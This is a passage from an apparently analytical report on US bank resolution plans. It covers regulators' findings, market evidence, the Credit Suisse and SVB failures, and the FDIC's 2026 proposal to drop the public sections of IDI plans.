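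It is also unclear why the agencies did not call their criticism of American Express a shortcoming. Gould described it as "non-'shortcoming'" feedback, so it had no formal grade. Yet the agencies' own rule defines a shortcoming by questions about feasibility, and according to Sanneh the agencies had such doubts. They may have wanted to be lenient with a company filing its first plan under new guidance, much as they had been with the first plans under the 2011 rule. They may also distinguish between an uncertain strategy and a plan with something missing, or they may have become more reluctant to use the word "shortcoming". A count of formal findings would not distinguish American Express from a bank whose plan raised no concerns.

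### Better banks or more lenient regulators

The number of findings has fallen, perhaps because the banks became better at preparing for failure, because the agencies became less willing to criticize them, or both. The importance of each explanation may vary from year to year.

The evidence that the plans really improved is fairly good up to 2024, because deficiencies disappeared while the agencies were raising their demands. Gould, who thinks the demands excessive, has described how they grew from planning, to planning plus capabilities, and then to assurance that the capabilities work (*OCC Comptroller Calls Resolution Plan Requirements an "Extralegal" Process*). The agencies also started testing derivatives calculations under new conditions, and the FDIC judged Citigroup's plan not credible, which probably would not have happened if the agencies had merely become more lenient. Politics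 does not explain the earlier rounds well, since the agencies found shortcomings at the most banks in 2019, when President Trump's appointees led the FDIC and supervision at the Federal Reserve.

JPMorgan's record on derivatives complicates the case for improvement. The agencies decided in December 2016 that the bank had fixed its deficiency in this area, but in 2024 they found a shortcoming on the same broad subject. The first problem was a missing analysis, while the second concerned calculations under changed conditions. The 2024 finding therefore seems to reflect a harder test rather than a failure of the earlier fix, but it also shows that a judgment of "adequately corrected" guarantees little about later reviews.

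The case that the agencies were lenient is stronger for 2026. Moore & Van Allen, a law firm that advises banks on regulation, linked the restrained letters to the administration's wider deregulation and to staff shortages at the agencies. The firm also saw a greater willingness to rely on banks' internal checks, in line with the Federal Reserve's recently updated principles for supervision. It did not conclude that the standards had fallen, since the agencies still expected progress and planned more testing. The change extended beyond resolution plans. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticizing banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The agencies' treatment of American Express also suggests that they can have serious doubts without recording a shortcoming.

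The type of plan is a third explanation. The GSIBs filed targeted plans in 2025, as they had in 2021, when the agencies found only one shortcoming. The change from one to zero is small, and it is much weaker evidence about either the banks or their regulators than the drop from four banks in 2024 to none in 2026 seems to be.

The most direct evidence to help separate these explanations would be published results from the same test in successive rounds. In 2024 the agencies knew from testing how far the banks' methods fell short under unfamiliar conditions. They could rerun that test on later plans and publish the error as a percentage, without revealing any bank's positions. Smaller errors would show that the banks had improved. If the agencies had stopped running the test, outsiders would know that the clean result rested on weaker evidence.

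Another check would be to grade old and new plans by the same standard. An auditor with access to the agencies' working papers, as GAO had between 2014 and 2016, could compare the weaknesses that staff recorded in the 2025 plans with those that counted as shortcomings in 2019. If similar weaknesses had received milder grades in the 2025 plans, or none, that would be good evidence of leniency. The agencies could make this comparison easier by publishing how many concerns their staff raised in each round, including those that received no formal grade.

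It would also help if both agencies routinely published their separate grades. In the Citigroup case, the two regulators graded the same weakness differently, and publishing both grades would make a change in one agency's threshold easier to see. The 2027 reviews will at least allow a fairer comparison, because the GSIBs will file full plans again and the agencies have said they expect to do more of their own testing.

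## Evidence from markets and from the bank failures of 2023

Critics of the public sections wanted them to inform creditors and investors, who could then charge a bank more if its failure looked likely to be disorderly. If the summaries or the published letters had this effect, it should show up in market prices. The bank failures of 2023 also provide evidence, because Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had both filed plans with American regulators before they collapsed.

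### The cost of capital after the first filings

*Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018), the main statistical study, tests whether living wills reduced the subsidy that large banks get from the expectation of a bailout. Investors who think the government will rescue a bank accept a lower return, so the bank can raise money more cheaply. If living wills make a rescue less likely, the bank's cost of capital should rise.

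The study covers 159 publicly listed American banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 had to file plans. For each bank, the economists averaged the cost of its deposits, other debt and equity, weighted by how much of each it used. They took the costs of deposits and other debt from the bank's accounts. They calculated the cost of equity as the return that would reconcile the bank's share price with analysts' forecasts of its earnings.

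The banks that had to file were much larger than the rest, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Cetorelli and Traina instead built a "synthetic control" for each filing bank, a weighted mix of banks that did not file. They chose the weights so that, before the requirement took effect, the mix matched the real bank's cost of capital and other characteristics as closely as possible. They then measured how far the two diverged once it was in effect. The staggered filing dates of 2012 and 2013 made it a little easier to separate the effect of the plans from other events.

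They found that the requirement raised a bank's cost of capital by 22 basis points on average (0.22 percentage points), or about 10 percent of its total funding costs. They multiplied each bank's increase by its assets and arrived at a total of about $42 billion a year. The six largest banks accounted for roughly nine-tenths of this. Some of the individual estimates are surprising:

| Bank | Assets in 2011 ($ billion) | Estimated rise (basis points) | Implied cost per year ($ billion) |
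|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,266 | 27 | 6.1 |
| Bank of America | 2,137 | 43 | 9.2 |
| Citigroup | 1,874 | 76 | 14.2 |
| Wells Fargo | 1,314 | 9 | 1.2 |
| BNY Mellon | 326 | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| State Street | 216 | 3 | 0.1 |
| American Express | 152 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Discover Financial | 69 | 88 | 0.6 |

(The paper's text gives Citigroup's $14 billion to Wells Fargo by mistake.)

Two results support the economists' explanation. The cost of deposits did not change measurably, which makes sense because deposit insurance protects most depositors whether or not the government would rescue the bank. The increase also tended to be larger at banks that had looked more dangerous to the financial system in 2011, although each of the two measures of danger explained only about a fifth of the variation. But Discover, a fairly small credit card company, had the largest increase, while BNY Mellon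 and State Street, both GSIBs, had almost none, which the theory does not predict.

There are other reasons for caution. Stress tests and new capital and liquidity rules also fell mainly on large banks in these years. No mix of small banks can fully match JPMorgan, and the average market value of the filing banks was more than four times that of their synthetic controls. Most of the effect came from the cost of equity, which rose by about 80 basis points, while the effect on debt other than deposits was small and imprecise. Cetorelli and Traina point out that much of this debt is short-term and backed by collateral, so it would not respond much to a change in the risk of failure. But the equity measure depends on analysts' forecasts. If investors marked down a bank's shares because they expected regulation to reduce its profits, and analysts were slow to change their forecasts, the measured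 cost of equity would rise even if expectations of bailouts had not changed.

In a blog post on the study, Cetorelli (2018) wrote that markets had "anticipated" a significant reduction in the subsidy. That reading seems fair. The study is decent evidence that the filing requirement, perhaps together with other rules, made investors less confident of a rescue.

The study provides almost no evidence about the effect of publication, because every bank that filed a plan also had to publish a summary, which left no comparison group of banks that filed only confidentially. The measured effect could have come from the law itself, from the changes banks made, or from the agencies' private pressure. The summaries are a less likely cause, since people GAO interviewed found the ones from 2012 through 2014 uninformative and the study's sample ends in 2016.

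### Prices around the publication dates

An event study would be a more direct test, because it measures whether the prices of a bank's shares, bonds or credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) moved unusually in the day or two around an announcement. No one seems to have published an event study of the release of public sections, or of the April 2016 letters in which regulators found five banks' plans not credible.

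Researchers have studied the Dodd-Frank Act more than the resolution plans themselves. Winters, in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail after the Dodd-Frank Act*, found that the largest banks' shares reacted very little to the process of ending "too big to fail". Smaller banks' shares had some negative returns, which is odd if the largest banks had the most to lose. Cetorelli and Traina cite a 2016 paper by Acharya, Anginer and Warburton that found no change in the interest premium on banks' bonds around the passage of the Act.

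The market reaction to the April 2016 letters would be hard to study. JPMorgan reported its quarterly earnings on the same morning, so it would be difficult to tell which news moved its shares. It is also unclear which way prices should have moved. A creditor who learned that JPMorgan's plan was not credible might have expected larger losses in a bankruptcy, which would make the bank's bonds less attractive, or might have concluded that the government would have to rescue the bank, which would make them more attractive.

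Averages could also hide a reaction, since the same announcement was bad news for State Street and fairly good news for Citigroup. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) note a similar problem in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, which is that a standard event study can't distinguish small price movements from large ones in opposite directions. Using a method that avoids this problem, they found that the tests produced information about individual banks and the industry. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that investors valued the results partly as a guide to future dividends and share buybacks, but also as a signal of how resilient the banks were.

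So investors do pay attention to some supervisory disclosures about named banks. The Federal Reserve publishes stress test results as figures for each bank under a common scenario, so an investor can rank the banks in minutes. Investors can't rank banks that way from the public sections, and the 2016 letters were only a partial improvement. The letters did allow some comparisons between banks that the uniform announcement of August 2014 had not. According to Fox, analysts at the investment bank KBW argued that extra regulatory costs would hit two of the banks harder than their larger rivals because the two had lower expenses.

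Carmassi and Herring's article and GAO's interviews are still the main evidence on the text of the summaries. Neither shows whether anyone lent to a bank on different terms after reading its summary.

### Credit Suisse's summary and the agencies' findings

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, filed resolution plans in the United States because of its large business in New York. In December 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018) announced that the agencies had found shortcomings in the plans of Credit Suisse and three other foreign banks. Two years later the agencies told Credit Suisse that it had satisfactorily addressed its shortcomings.

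The bank made much of this in the public section of its next plan. Credit Suisse's *U.S. Resolution Plan* (2021), dated December 17, 2021, calls the agencies' judgment "a significant milestone" that reinforced its belief that its American operations could fail in an orderly way. It describes two strategies:

- For the whole group, the Swiss regulator FINMA would put only the top Swiss parent company into resolution. The American companies would stay open and out of bankruptcy.
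- For the American operations alone, the American holding company would file for bankruptcy while its subsidiaries stayed solvent and wound down most of their business. American rules require the bank to assume for this purpose that its foreign parent cannot or will not provide enough support.

The bank considered a resolution of its American operations "improbable". It wrote that it had approved the plan only after "rigorous scrutiny". It also wrote that it could produce controlled, repeatable forecasts of its cash needs on demand, but acknowledged that a program to improve its forecasts of cash during the day was unfinished. The bank also summarized an investigation that had found serious failures of risk management in its dealings with Archegos, a hedge fund that had defaulted that March.

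A year later the agencies published a very different opinion. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (December 16, 2022) reported two deficiencies in Credit Suisse's plan, one in cash flow forecasting and one in governance. Credit Suisse was the only one of the 71 banking groups in the review with a deficiency. It had until May 31, 2023, to fix its governance and until July 2024 to fix its forecasts.

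In a blunter letter to the bank, the agencies said they could not assess whether the plan was feasible because it lacked detail and necessary information, Hannah Lang reported for Reuters. They also thought the weaknesses pointed to a "lack of appropriate internal review and coordination" before the bank filed the plan. According to American Banker's *Regulators flag problems with Credit Suisse and BNP's living wills*, the plan lacked the core elements that a targeted plan is supposed to update, which are capital, liquidity and a plan for recapitalization.

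The public section was therefore wrong, or at least far too confident, on both subjects where the agencies found deficiencies. An outsider who relied on it would have been misled for a year. In this case, a reader could learn much more from a short statement by the regulators than from the bank's own summary.

But the agencies' finding came after clients had withdrawn $88.3 billion from Credit Suisse between September 30 and November 11, according to Banking Dive. Those clients had many other reasons to leave, including the bank's large losses and string of scandals.

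### The Swiss decision in March 2023

A run on Credit Suisse began on March 15, 2023, days after SVB failed. On March 19 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The most detailed account of the authorities' options is *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that sets standards for resolution. It reports that the sale relied on a great deal of public support. The Swiss National Bank supplied ample liquidity, part of it backed by the government, and the government guaranteed some of UBS's potential losses. The authorities also wiped out a class of bonds designed to absorb losses.

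Neither strategy in the public section of Credit Suisse's American plan was used. The bank's American holding company did not file for bankruptcy, and FINMA did not put the parent into resolution. The bank's first deadline for correcting its plan was still more than ten weeks away.

FINMA was ready to use the group strategy. According to the FSB, if UBS had not agreed to the takeover that Sunday, FINMA would have imposed losses on the parent's bondholders and turned their claims into shares. FINMA had been meeting foreign regulators intensively since the summer of 2022. It had valued the bank for this purpose in November and again in March, and the valuations suggested that Credit Suisse would have reopened with very high equity, at about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The American and British authorities had said they were ready to support the plan.

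The Swiss authorities doubted that this would end the run. Clients had left Credit Suisse even though it met its capital requirements throughout, so it was reasonable to fear that more capital would not bring them back. The regulator FINMA wrote in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) that all the authorities involved had considered the takeover the best and most reliable way to stabilize the market quickly. It also concluded that future resolution plans must allow for faster runs and more kinds of crisis, and that authorities should rehearse them regularly. Some measures in the bank's separate recovery plan, which was meant to keep it from failing, had turned out not to work as planned.

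### Silicon Valley Bank's first plan

SVB had $209 billion in assets when it failed, below the $250 billion threshold for a 165(d) plan, so the relevant document is its IDI plan. The FDIC suspended the requirement for IDI plans in November 2018 while it considered changing its rule. In January 2021, it lifted the suspension for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. SVB was one of 21 banks that filed on December 1, 2022, and the FDIC (2023) later confirmed that this was SVB's first plan.

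*FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The office, an independent watchdog inside the agency, examined internal documents and interviewed officials. It estimated that without the suspension SVB would probably have filed a plan in 2019, leaving time for the FDIC to criticize the plan and for the bank to improve it.

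The FDIC takes about four months to first review an IDI plan. SVB failed little more than three months after submitting its plan, before the FDIC had finished its review or given the bank any feedback. One division of the FDIC had the plan, but the division that does much of the practical work of handling failed banks got access only on March 9, 2023, the day before the failure. Its staff were generally unfamiliar with the agency's new procedures for large regional banks and used their procedures for other banks instead.

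The plan would not have helped them much. FDIC officials told GAO that it did not list possible buyers for the whole bank or for its parts, and did not explain how much cash the bank would need, where that cash would come from or how the bank would communicate in a crisis. (These officials had just been through a difficult weekend and had some reason to blame the plan.)

The FDIC posted the public sections of all 21 plans in January 2023, so SVB's was available for about two months before the bank failed. That section could not have summarized an analysis that the bank had left out of the full plan. The FDIC had not yet formed an opinion of the plan, so it had not published one.

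The speed of the failure would have made any plan hard to use. Before 2023 the FDIC had assumed that it would closely monitor a failing regional bank for about six months and then have up to 90 days to prepare. With SVB it had one day. Two other large banks failed that spring, and the three cases differed in how much planning the FDIC had to work with:

| Bank | IDI plan when the bank failed | Final preparation time | What the FDIC did | Emergency exception |
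|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVB, March 10 | First plan, review unfinished | 1 day | Set up a bridge bank, then sold it to First Citizens | Yes |
| Signature Bank, March 12 | None (first plan due in June) | 2 days | Set up a bridge bank, then sold nearly all its deposits and some of its loans to Flagstar | Yes |
| First Republic, May 1 | Third plan, review unfinished | 4 days, after weeks of withdrawals | Sold it directly to JPMorgan Chase | No |

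The exception in the last column frees the FDIC from its duty to choose the cheapest solution for the deposit insurance fund if a failure threatens the financial system. On the Friday SVB failed, the FDIC moved only insured deposits into a new temporary bank. On Sunday, after its board voted unanimously, the FDIC (2023) wrote to the Treasury Secretary to recommend the exception. It then set up the bridge bank and protected all deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

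First Republic's resolution was the smoothest of the three. FDIC officials considered its plan more mature than SVB's because it had been through earlier rounds of review, and some of the staff who handle failed banks had seen it in advance. Planning may have helped, but First Republic also survived for seven weeks after SVB failed, which gave the FDIC time to find a buyer. The smoother resolution could be due to the planning, the extra time, or both.

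### Planning without publication

In a speech to banking lawyers, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould (2026) pointed out that neither Credit Suisse nor SVB followed its plan and said he had found no clear evidence that IDI plans help the FDIC resolve large banks. He also quoted the Swiss finance minister of the time, who said that winding up a global bank under the "too big to fail" plan would be legally possible but would do considerable economic damage.

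One reply is that neither bank failed in the way that American group plans assume, with a parent company filing for bankruptcy in the United States. Credit Suisse's crisis was in Zurich, and the Swiss authorities sold the whole group before any American company had to file. This is a good defense of the American part of Credit Suisse's plan, which nobody had a reason to use. It is a weaker defense of the group strategy, which the authorities could have used but chose not to.

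This defense is weaker for SVB, because an IDI plan assumes an FDIC receivership, which is what happened. A better defense is that the FDIC never had a finished plan to follow. SVB's case is evidence against a late, incomplete plan that the people handling the failure had barely seen, but it is little evidence of how a good plan would have performed.

The other reply is that preparation can help even if nobody follows the plan. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, said in FINMA (2023) that planning had given the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago". The FSB agreed, and concluded that the events had shown its framework to be sound. Both had an interest in saying so, because FINMA had overseen the planning and the FSB had written the standards. But the planning did produce valuations, draft documents and meetings with foreign regulators, and these gave the Swiss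 government an alternative to accepting whatever terms UBS offered or facing a disorderly collapse.

The option of resolution is worth less if governments will never use it. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor who advised the Swiss government after the crisis, wrote in *Swiss Too-Big-To-Fail Approach and the Feasibility of Resolution* (2023) that there was "a very good chance" that the authorities would decline to put UBS into resolution even with better planning. He was more hopeful about Switzerland's smaller systemically important banks, where stricter demands for credible plans could substantially improve the chance of an orderly failure.

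In its 2024 rule on IDI plans, the FDIC wrote that it had lacked information it needed to market SVB and Signature, and that current, thorough plans would have helped. A list of buyers might have shortened the 16 days between SVB's failure and its sale. But better planning probably would not have removed the need for the emergency exception. According to the FSB, the authorities used the exception mainly because depositors might flee other banks with similar businesses or funding, and SVB's plan could not have done much to reduce that risk.

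None of these benefits, real or potential, depended on a public section. FINMA and its foreign counterparts worked from confidential material. The FDIC staff who needed SVB's plan needed the full version, and for three months the FDIC's own internal arrangements hindered their access to it. Both failures would probably have unfolded the same way without the public summaries.

The case for publishing the regulators' findings is stronger. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action, but it published some facts about its supervision only after the bank was gone. It now complains that it has no power to publish its enforcement proceedings regularly. FINMA did publish assessments of how easily the big Swiss banks could be resolved. *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*, released after the takeover, reported that both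 banks had made progress in 2022. The American agencies had looked at a different part of Credit Suisse and found two deficiencies in its plan, which a creditor would have wanted to know about as well as the progress.

Credit Suisse is also a test of the fear that published criticism will cause a run. In December 2022 the agencies announced serious weaknesses at the bank, including one in cash forecasting. It had just lost tens of billions of dollars in deposits, so this was when such a finding was most likely to frighten people. Yet the FSB found that the bank's liquidity gradually improved between November and early March, and it traced the second run to SVB's failure, a delay in the bank's annual report and a large shareholder's public statement. This is only one case, and wealthy clients in Zurich or Singapore may never have heard about a plan for the bank's American operations.

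## The dispute over the plans' value and the 2026 proposal to end some public summaries

The most detailed recent criticism of resolution plans comes from Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency. He drafted plans for banks and other financial companies from the first years of the requirement, and banks hired him to check the models behind them. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, Gould (2026) asked an audience of banking lawyers in January whether the plans were worth what banks and agencies spent on them. Travis Hill, the chairman of the FDIC, has a narrower complaint, mainly about what IDI plans contain. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to remove more than half of that content and to end the public sections of IDI plans.

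### Gould's case against the plans

In Gould's experience, several teams at a bank and at the agencies work on each plan for months or even years. He considers the result a "compliance exercise", too long for the directors of a failing bank to consult. He thinks the exercise survives partly because whole divisions at banks and regulators, along with consultants and lawyers, depend on it. His opinion deserves some weight because he has written the confidential sections, which outsiders can't read. It also fits the doubts that GAO heard in its interviews before 2016.

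His legal objection is that the agencies treated guidance as binding. An American agency must generally propose a rule and consider public comments before it can bind companies. Guidance can skip this step because it is supposed to be advisory. But when the agencies issued guidance for the GSIBs' 2017 plans, they told the banks to "satisfactorily address" it, and a bank whose plan failed could eventually face a forced sale of businesses. The banks generally followed the guidance in their 2017 plans. The agencies asked for comments on largely the same text in 2018 and finalized it in 2019.

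Gould objects most to four calculations in the guidance and letters, which bankers call RLAP, RLEN, RCAP and RCEN. RLAP and RLEN are the liquidity calculations that JPMorgan had to rebuild in 2016, and RCAP and RCEN are their capital equivalents. Gould, who has validated such models, says they depend heavily on assumptions and are less rigorous than other financial models. Banks have nonetheless built the results into their internal triggers, so estimates that no statute mentions could help determine when a GSIB files for bankruptcy.

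The procedural complaint is strong for the 2017 plans and weaker for later ones, because the agencies eventually took comments. Gould overstates it in places. He calls "shortcoming" one of many terms "not found in law". The term isn't in the statute, but the agencies defined it in their 2019 joint rule.

Gould has a better example in the "assurance framework" that the agencies first demanded in their 2024 letters. When he abstained from the vote on the GSIB letters in May 2026, Gould (2026) acknowledged that they were "relatively benign" but objected that the agencies had used them to judge banks against this and other requirements from earlier letters. He also wrote that the failure of a GSIB would almost certainly not go according to plan, and that the agencies should stop trying to eliminate that risk. His prediction is probably right, but it is also a reason to want the backup strategies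 he was criticizing, because a bank needs them most when events depart from its main plan.

Gould considers IDI plans harder to justify than 165(d) plans. Congress expressly required 165(d) plans, while the FDIC based its IDI rule on three general provisions of banking law that do not mention resolution plans. The managers' role also differs. In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a company's managers normally propose the reorganization, so it makes sense for them to plan it. In a receivership, the FDIC takes over and the managers have no comparable role, so Gould thinks an IDI plan amounts to a bank telling the FDIC how to do its job.

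Gould also cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that failed banks have cost the FDIC at least $45 billion extra over fifteen years, $41 billion of it because the resolution process became less efficient. Gould worries that planning contributed to this. The estimate is weak evidence that it did, because Ohlrogge dates the rise in costs from the start of the financial crisis, years before the IDI rule existed, and the rule covered only banks with at least $50 billion in assets.

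For 165(d) plans, Gould proposes a filing every five to ten years, with updates only to what has changed. Less frequent filing would also affect what the public learns, because each of the GSIBs' five rounds of filings between 2017 and 2025 led to published findings. A five-year cycle starting in 2017 would have produced two rounds in that period, and a ten-year cycle only one.

### Hill's case for operational data

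Hill's argument goes back to April 2023, weeks after SVB failed. According to Cleary Gottlieb, he said then that he was skeptical of making banks describe failure scenarios that were "extremely unlikely to happen". The FDIC and the bidders would decide how to sell a failed regional bank, regardless of what the bank had written in its plan. He voted against the current IDI rule in June 2024 and criticized "thumbs-up thumbs-down votes on entire plans" in his statement (FDIC, 2024). In 2025 he said the rule was based on the wrong lessons from the 2023 failures, especially in its emphasis on bridge banks.

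Hill wants banks to supply facts that FDIC staff would need in the first hours of a failure. If a bank with $150 billion in assets failed on a Friday, the staff would need to know when that evening's processing ends so they could stop or redirect payments. They would need to know which employees also work for the parent company and which vendors can cancel their contracts so they could keep the bank running. To sell the bank, they would need to be able to show bidders its loans and deposits almost immediately. An explanation of why another bank might want to buy the credit card business would be less useful, particularly if that bank were also in trouble.

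Along with its proposal on IDI plans, the FDIC proposed to pay banks to prepare this kind of information, by means of lower deposit insurance premiums. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) describes two voluntary discounts for large banks, each of half a basis point (0.005 percent) a year:

- A bank earns the first by filling a virtual data room, an online store of documents for bidders, within 48 hours.
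- It earns the second by giving the FDIC temporary access to data such as its ledger and its deposit and loan records, so that the FDIC can build systems to receive them in a failure.

The premium is a percentage of the difference between a bank's assets and its tangible equity. If that difference is $200 billion, each discount saves the bank $10 million a year, which is probably enough for the bank to take it seriously.

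The data room test has a clear advantage over a narrative plan because the FDIC can see whether a bank has done what it said it could do. Banks would get no partial credit, but they would get at least four weeks' notice, whereas the FDIC had one day with SVB. Sullivan & Cromwell also point out that the FDIC did not discuss the risks to cybersecurity and privacy. Gould shares part of this concern. He called the discounts "creative", but in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) he said a regulator should be clear about how it protects the data it collects, and recalled a breach of bank data at his own agency.

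### The case for keeping the plans

The FDIC took the opposite view two years earlier. When it adopted the current rule, the FDIC (2024) required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to file comprehensive plans that met higher standards, because it expected these plans to help it resolve a large bank efficiently. When it first required IDI plans in 2012, its purpose was "extensive planning in cooperation with" the bank (quoted in Freshfields, *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements*, 2026). On this view, the bank supports the FDIC's work rather than doing it, because the bank knows things about itself that a receiver will need, and the FDIC can ask better questions after reading the bank's analysis.

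The inspector general's report on the 2023 failures supports this view more than Gould suggests. Gould quoted its conclusion that the FDIC's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature". But as he acknowledged in a footnote to his speech, the inspector general also found that the FDIC should improve the plans, and attributed their weaknesses partly to the suspension of filings from 2018 to 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them. These findings support more continuous planning and more reviewers at least as much as they support shorter plans.

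Operational data would also miss some of the problems that the agencies found in 165(d) plans. In 2016, a list of JPMorgan's subsidiaries and their cash balances would not have shown that foreign authorities might trap money the parent needed elsewhere. To see that risk, someone had to think through how the bank's failure would unfold. Hill and Gould would presumably answer that the FDIC should do this for insured banks. In principle it could, but it may not have enough staff to do so for 32 banks.

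Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, expected credible plans to help more at Switzerland's smaller systemically important banks than at UBS. If the same is true in the United States, the FDIC would stop judging whether plans are credible at some of the banks where that judgment could help most. However, Swiss and American law differ, and Tarullo was not discussing IDI plans.

Critics such as Thomas Hoenig wanted more disclosure to benefit markets, but there is little evidence that creditors use the information. A stronger reason to publish the agencies' findings is that doing so lets outsiders scrutinize the regulators as well as the banks. Because the agencies' letters to the GSIBs are public, anyone can check Gould's complaint that the agencies created new requirements in them. If the agencies returned to private letters, as before 2016, they could keep adding requirements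 without outsiders knowing.

### The proposed rule for IDI plans

The FDIC's board voted unanimously for the proposal on June 25, 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and the text appeared in the Federal Register five days later. The FDIC would rename the documents from "resolution plans" to "resolution submissions" because they would no longer contain a plan.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
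|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | 48 banks with at least $50 billion in assets | 32 banks with at least $100 billion, a threshold that would rise with inflation from 2030 |
| Full filings | Every two years for nine banks in GSIB groups, every three for the rest | Every three years for all |
| Updates | Shorter supplements between full filings, and notices of major changes | Only a notice within 45 days of a major change |
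| Strategy | The larger banks must choose one and base it on a failure scenario | No strategy or scenario |
| Obstacles | Bank must analyze barriers to separating from its parent | Bank describes only its everyday reliance on affiliates |
| Operations | Key staff, critical services and information systems | Largely kept, with a map of computer systems and the daily cut-off times for processing |
| FDIC's judgment | May find a submission not credible and order a new one | Checks whether the submission meets the rule "in all material respects" |
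| Capabilities | FDIC may make a bank demonstrate them | No tests under this rule |
| Approval | Generally by the bank's board of directors | None by the board |
| Public section | Yes | No |

Cleary Gottlieb reports that the FDIC estimates these changes would save banks about $68 million in total, averaged over twelve years, and halve the paperwork for each submission. The FDIC had already waived the failure scenario and parts of the valuation, an estimate of what the bank and its parts would sell for, in April 2025.

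Ending credibility judgments would change the FDIC's review more than shortening the list of contents would. Under the current rule, the FDIC can find a submission not credible if the strategy is flawed (a test that applies only to banks with $100 billion or more) or if the bank has not supported its information with real capabilities and reasonable projections. The FDIC calls a serious problem a "material weakness" and a lesser one a "significant finding", similar to the deficiencies and shortcomings in 165(d) letters.

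Several commenters on the 2024 rule wanted the judgment removed because they considered it subjective and likely to vary over time. The agencies' disagreements over 165(d) plans give that criticism some support. But the proposed check on whether a submission meets the rule would mostly test completeness, so a bank could pass by describing a tangled structure accurately and in full. The FDIC expects to tell banks which parts of their submissions fall short, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that it said so only in the explanation of the proposal, not in the rule's text. The agency would lose the option to order a bank to resubmit.

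The change may be smaller in practice because the FDIC's approach is already lenient. In April 2025 the agency told banks that it was unlikely to find weaknesses if they responded to every content requirement, and that it would never formally declare a plan credible. The proposal would write this approach into the rule, and a later FDIC board would need a new rulemaking to undo it.

Cleary Gottlieb compares the proposal to the European Union's system, in which banks supply information and the authorities write the plans. The proposal would move the FDIC toward that system, since the FDIC would have to develop its own strategies from the banks' data. This change would not settle how much the public should see, because an authority can write plans itself and still publish its opinion of how ready each bank is, as the Swiss regulator FINMA has done.

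### The end of the IDI public section

Under the proposal, a bank would send the FDIC a single confidential filing. The FDIC attributed this change to "the shift away from analyses and strategy generated by covered IDIs" in its letter to banks, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026). The filing would consist of operational information for the FDIC's own preparations.

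The FDIC's stated reason explains why the summary of the strategy would go, since banks would no longer have a strategy to summarize, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the public section would. Public sections mostly describe a bank's business, and the FDIC would still collect descriptions of core business lines and main legal entities. Some of the new material, such as the map of computer systems, is clearly too sensitive to publish, but the bank could put it in a confidential section, as it does with sensitive material now. The FDIC's reason also doesn't address the agencies' reasoning when they divided the 165(d) plans in 2011, which was that harmless details should be public.

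The FDIC would have made a stronger argument by saying that the summaries were not worth the effort, since they repeated public information and few investors seemed to read them.

The loss would vary between banks. A customer of JPMorgan's main bank could still read the 165(d) public section for the whole group. But many regional banks are below the $250 billion threshold for 165(d) plans, so their IDI public sections may be the only published accounts of how they could be resolved. SVB was in this position. Its summary was of little use because its plan lacked basic information, but a better plan could have produced a better summary.

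Under the FDIC's proposal, banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets would stop filing altogether, so they would no longer have to publish public sections. The FDIC (2025) released public sections for six of these banks in November 2025. They were Zions, Valley National, East West, Comerica, City National and CIBC's American bank, according to regreport.info's *FDIC releases public sections of informational filings for resolution plans* (2025).

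Publication will be interrupted whatever happens to the proposal. The FDIC's board excused every covered bank from filing in 2027 and at least the smaller ones from filing in October 2026. Under the proposed transition, the first new submissions would be due at least 270 days after a final rule took effect.

The proposal had drawn mixed reactions by the time the comment period closed on August 31. Bautzer (2026), in *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, reported that some approved of the lighter requirements but that concerns remained.

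The proposal does not apply to 165(d) plans. The banking groups that file them must still write public sections under the current joint rule, and the agencies still post them. Freshfields confirms that the 165(d) requirements are "not being revised at this time". That could change. Hill has said that the FDIC is exploring reforms to those plans too, and Cleary Gottlieb advised banks to be ready for similar proposals. No statute requires the public sections of 165(d) plans, so the agencies could remove them without an act of Congress. The FDIC can change the IDI rule alone, but it would need the Federal Reserve's agreement to change the 165(d) rule.

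### Wider sharing of confidential FDIC information

On the same day, the FDIC's board proposed to loosen part 309 of its regulations, which governs the disclosure of confidential supervisory information. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Disclosure of Information* (2026) aims to let banks share this information more freely for "appropriate business purposes". Banks would no longer need the FDIC's approval to share it with affiliates or service providers, or in connection with a merger or the hiring of an executive (FDIC, 2026).

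A bank negotiating a merger could therefore show the other party its examination findings, and a bank hiring a chief risk officer could warn a candidate about the problems they would inherit. These changes are sensible, because people about to buy or run a bank should know what its examiners think. But the bank would choose who saw the findings, and it would share them for its own purposes. A depositor with $5 million in the bank would gain no right to see them. The FDIC would also simplify its procedures for Freedom of Information Act requests, but it can't remove the exemption for supervisory records, because it is in the statute.

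Gould voted for this proposal and asked for a final rule that went further. He told the board that regulators had kept too much secret for too long, and that doing so could hide changes in how they supervise banks. He wanted disclosure to serve accountability as well as banks' business needs.

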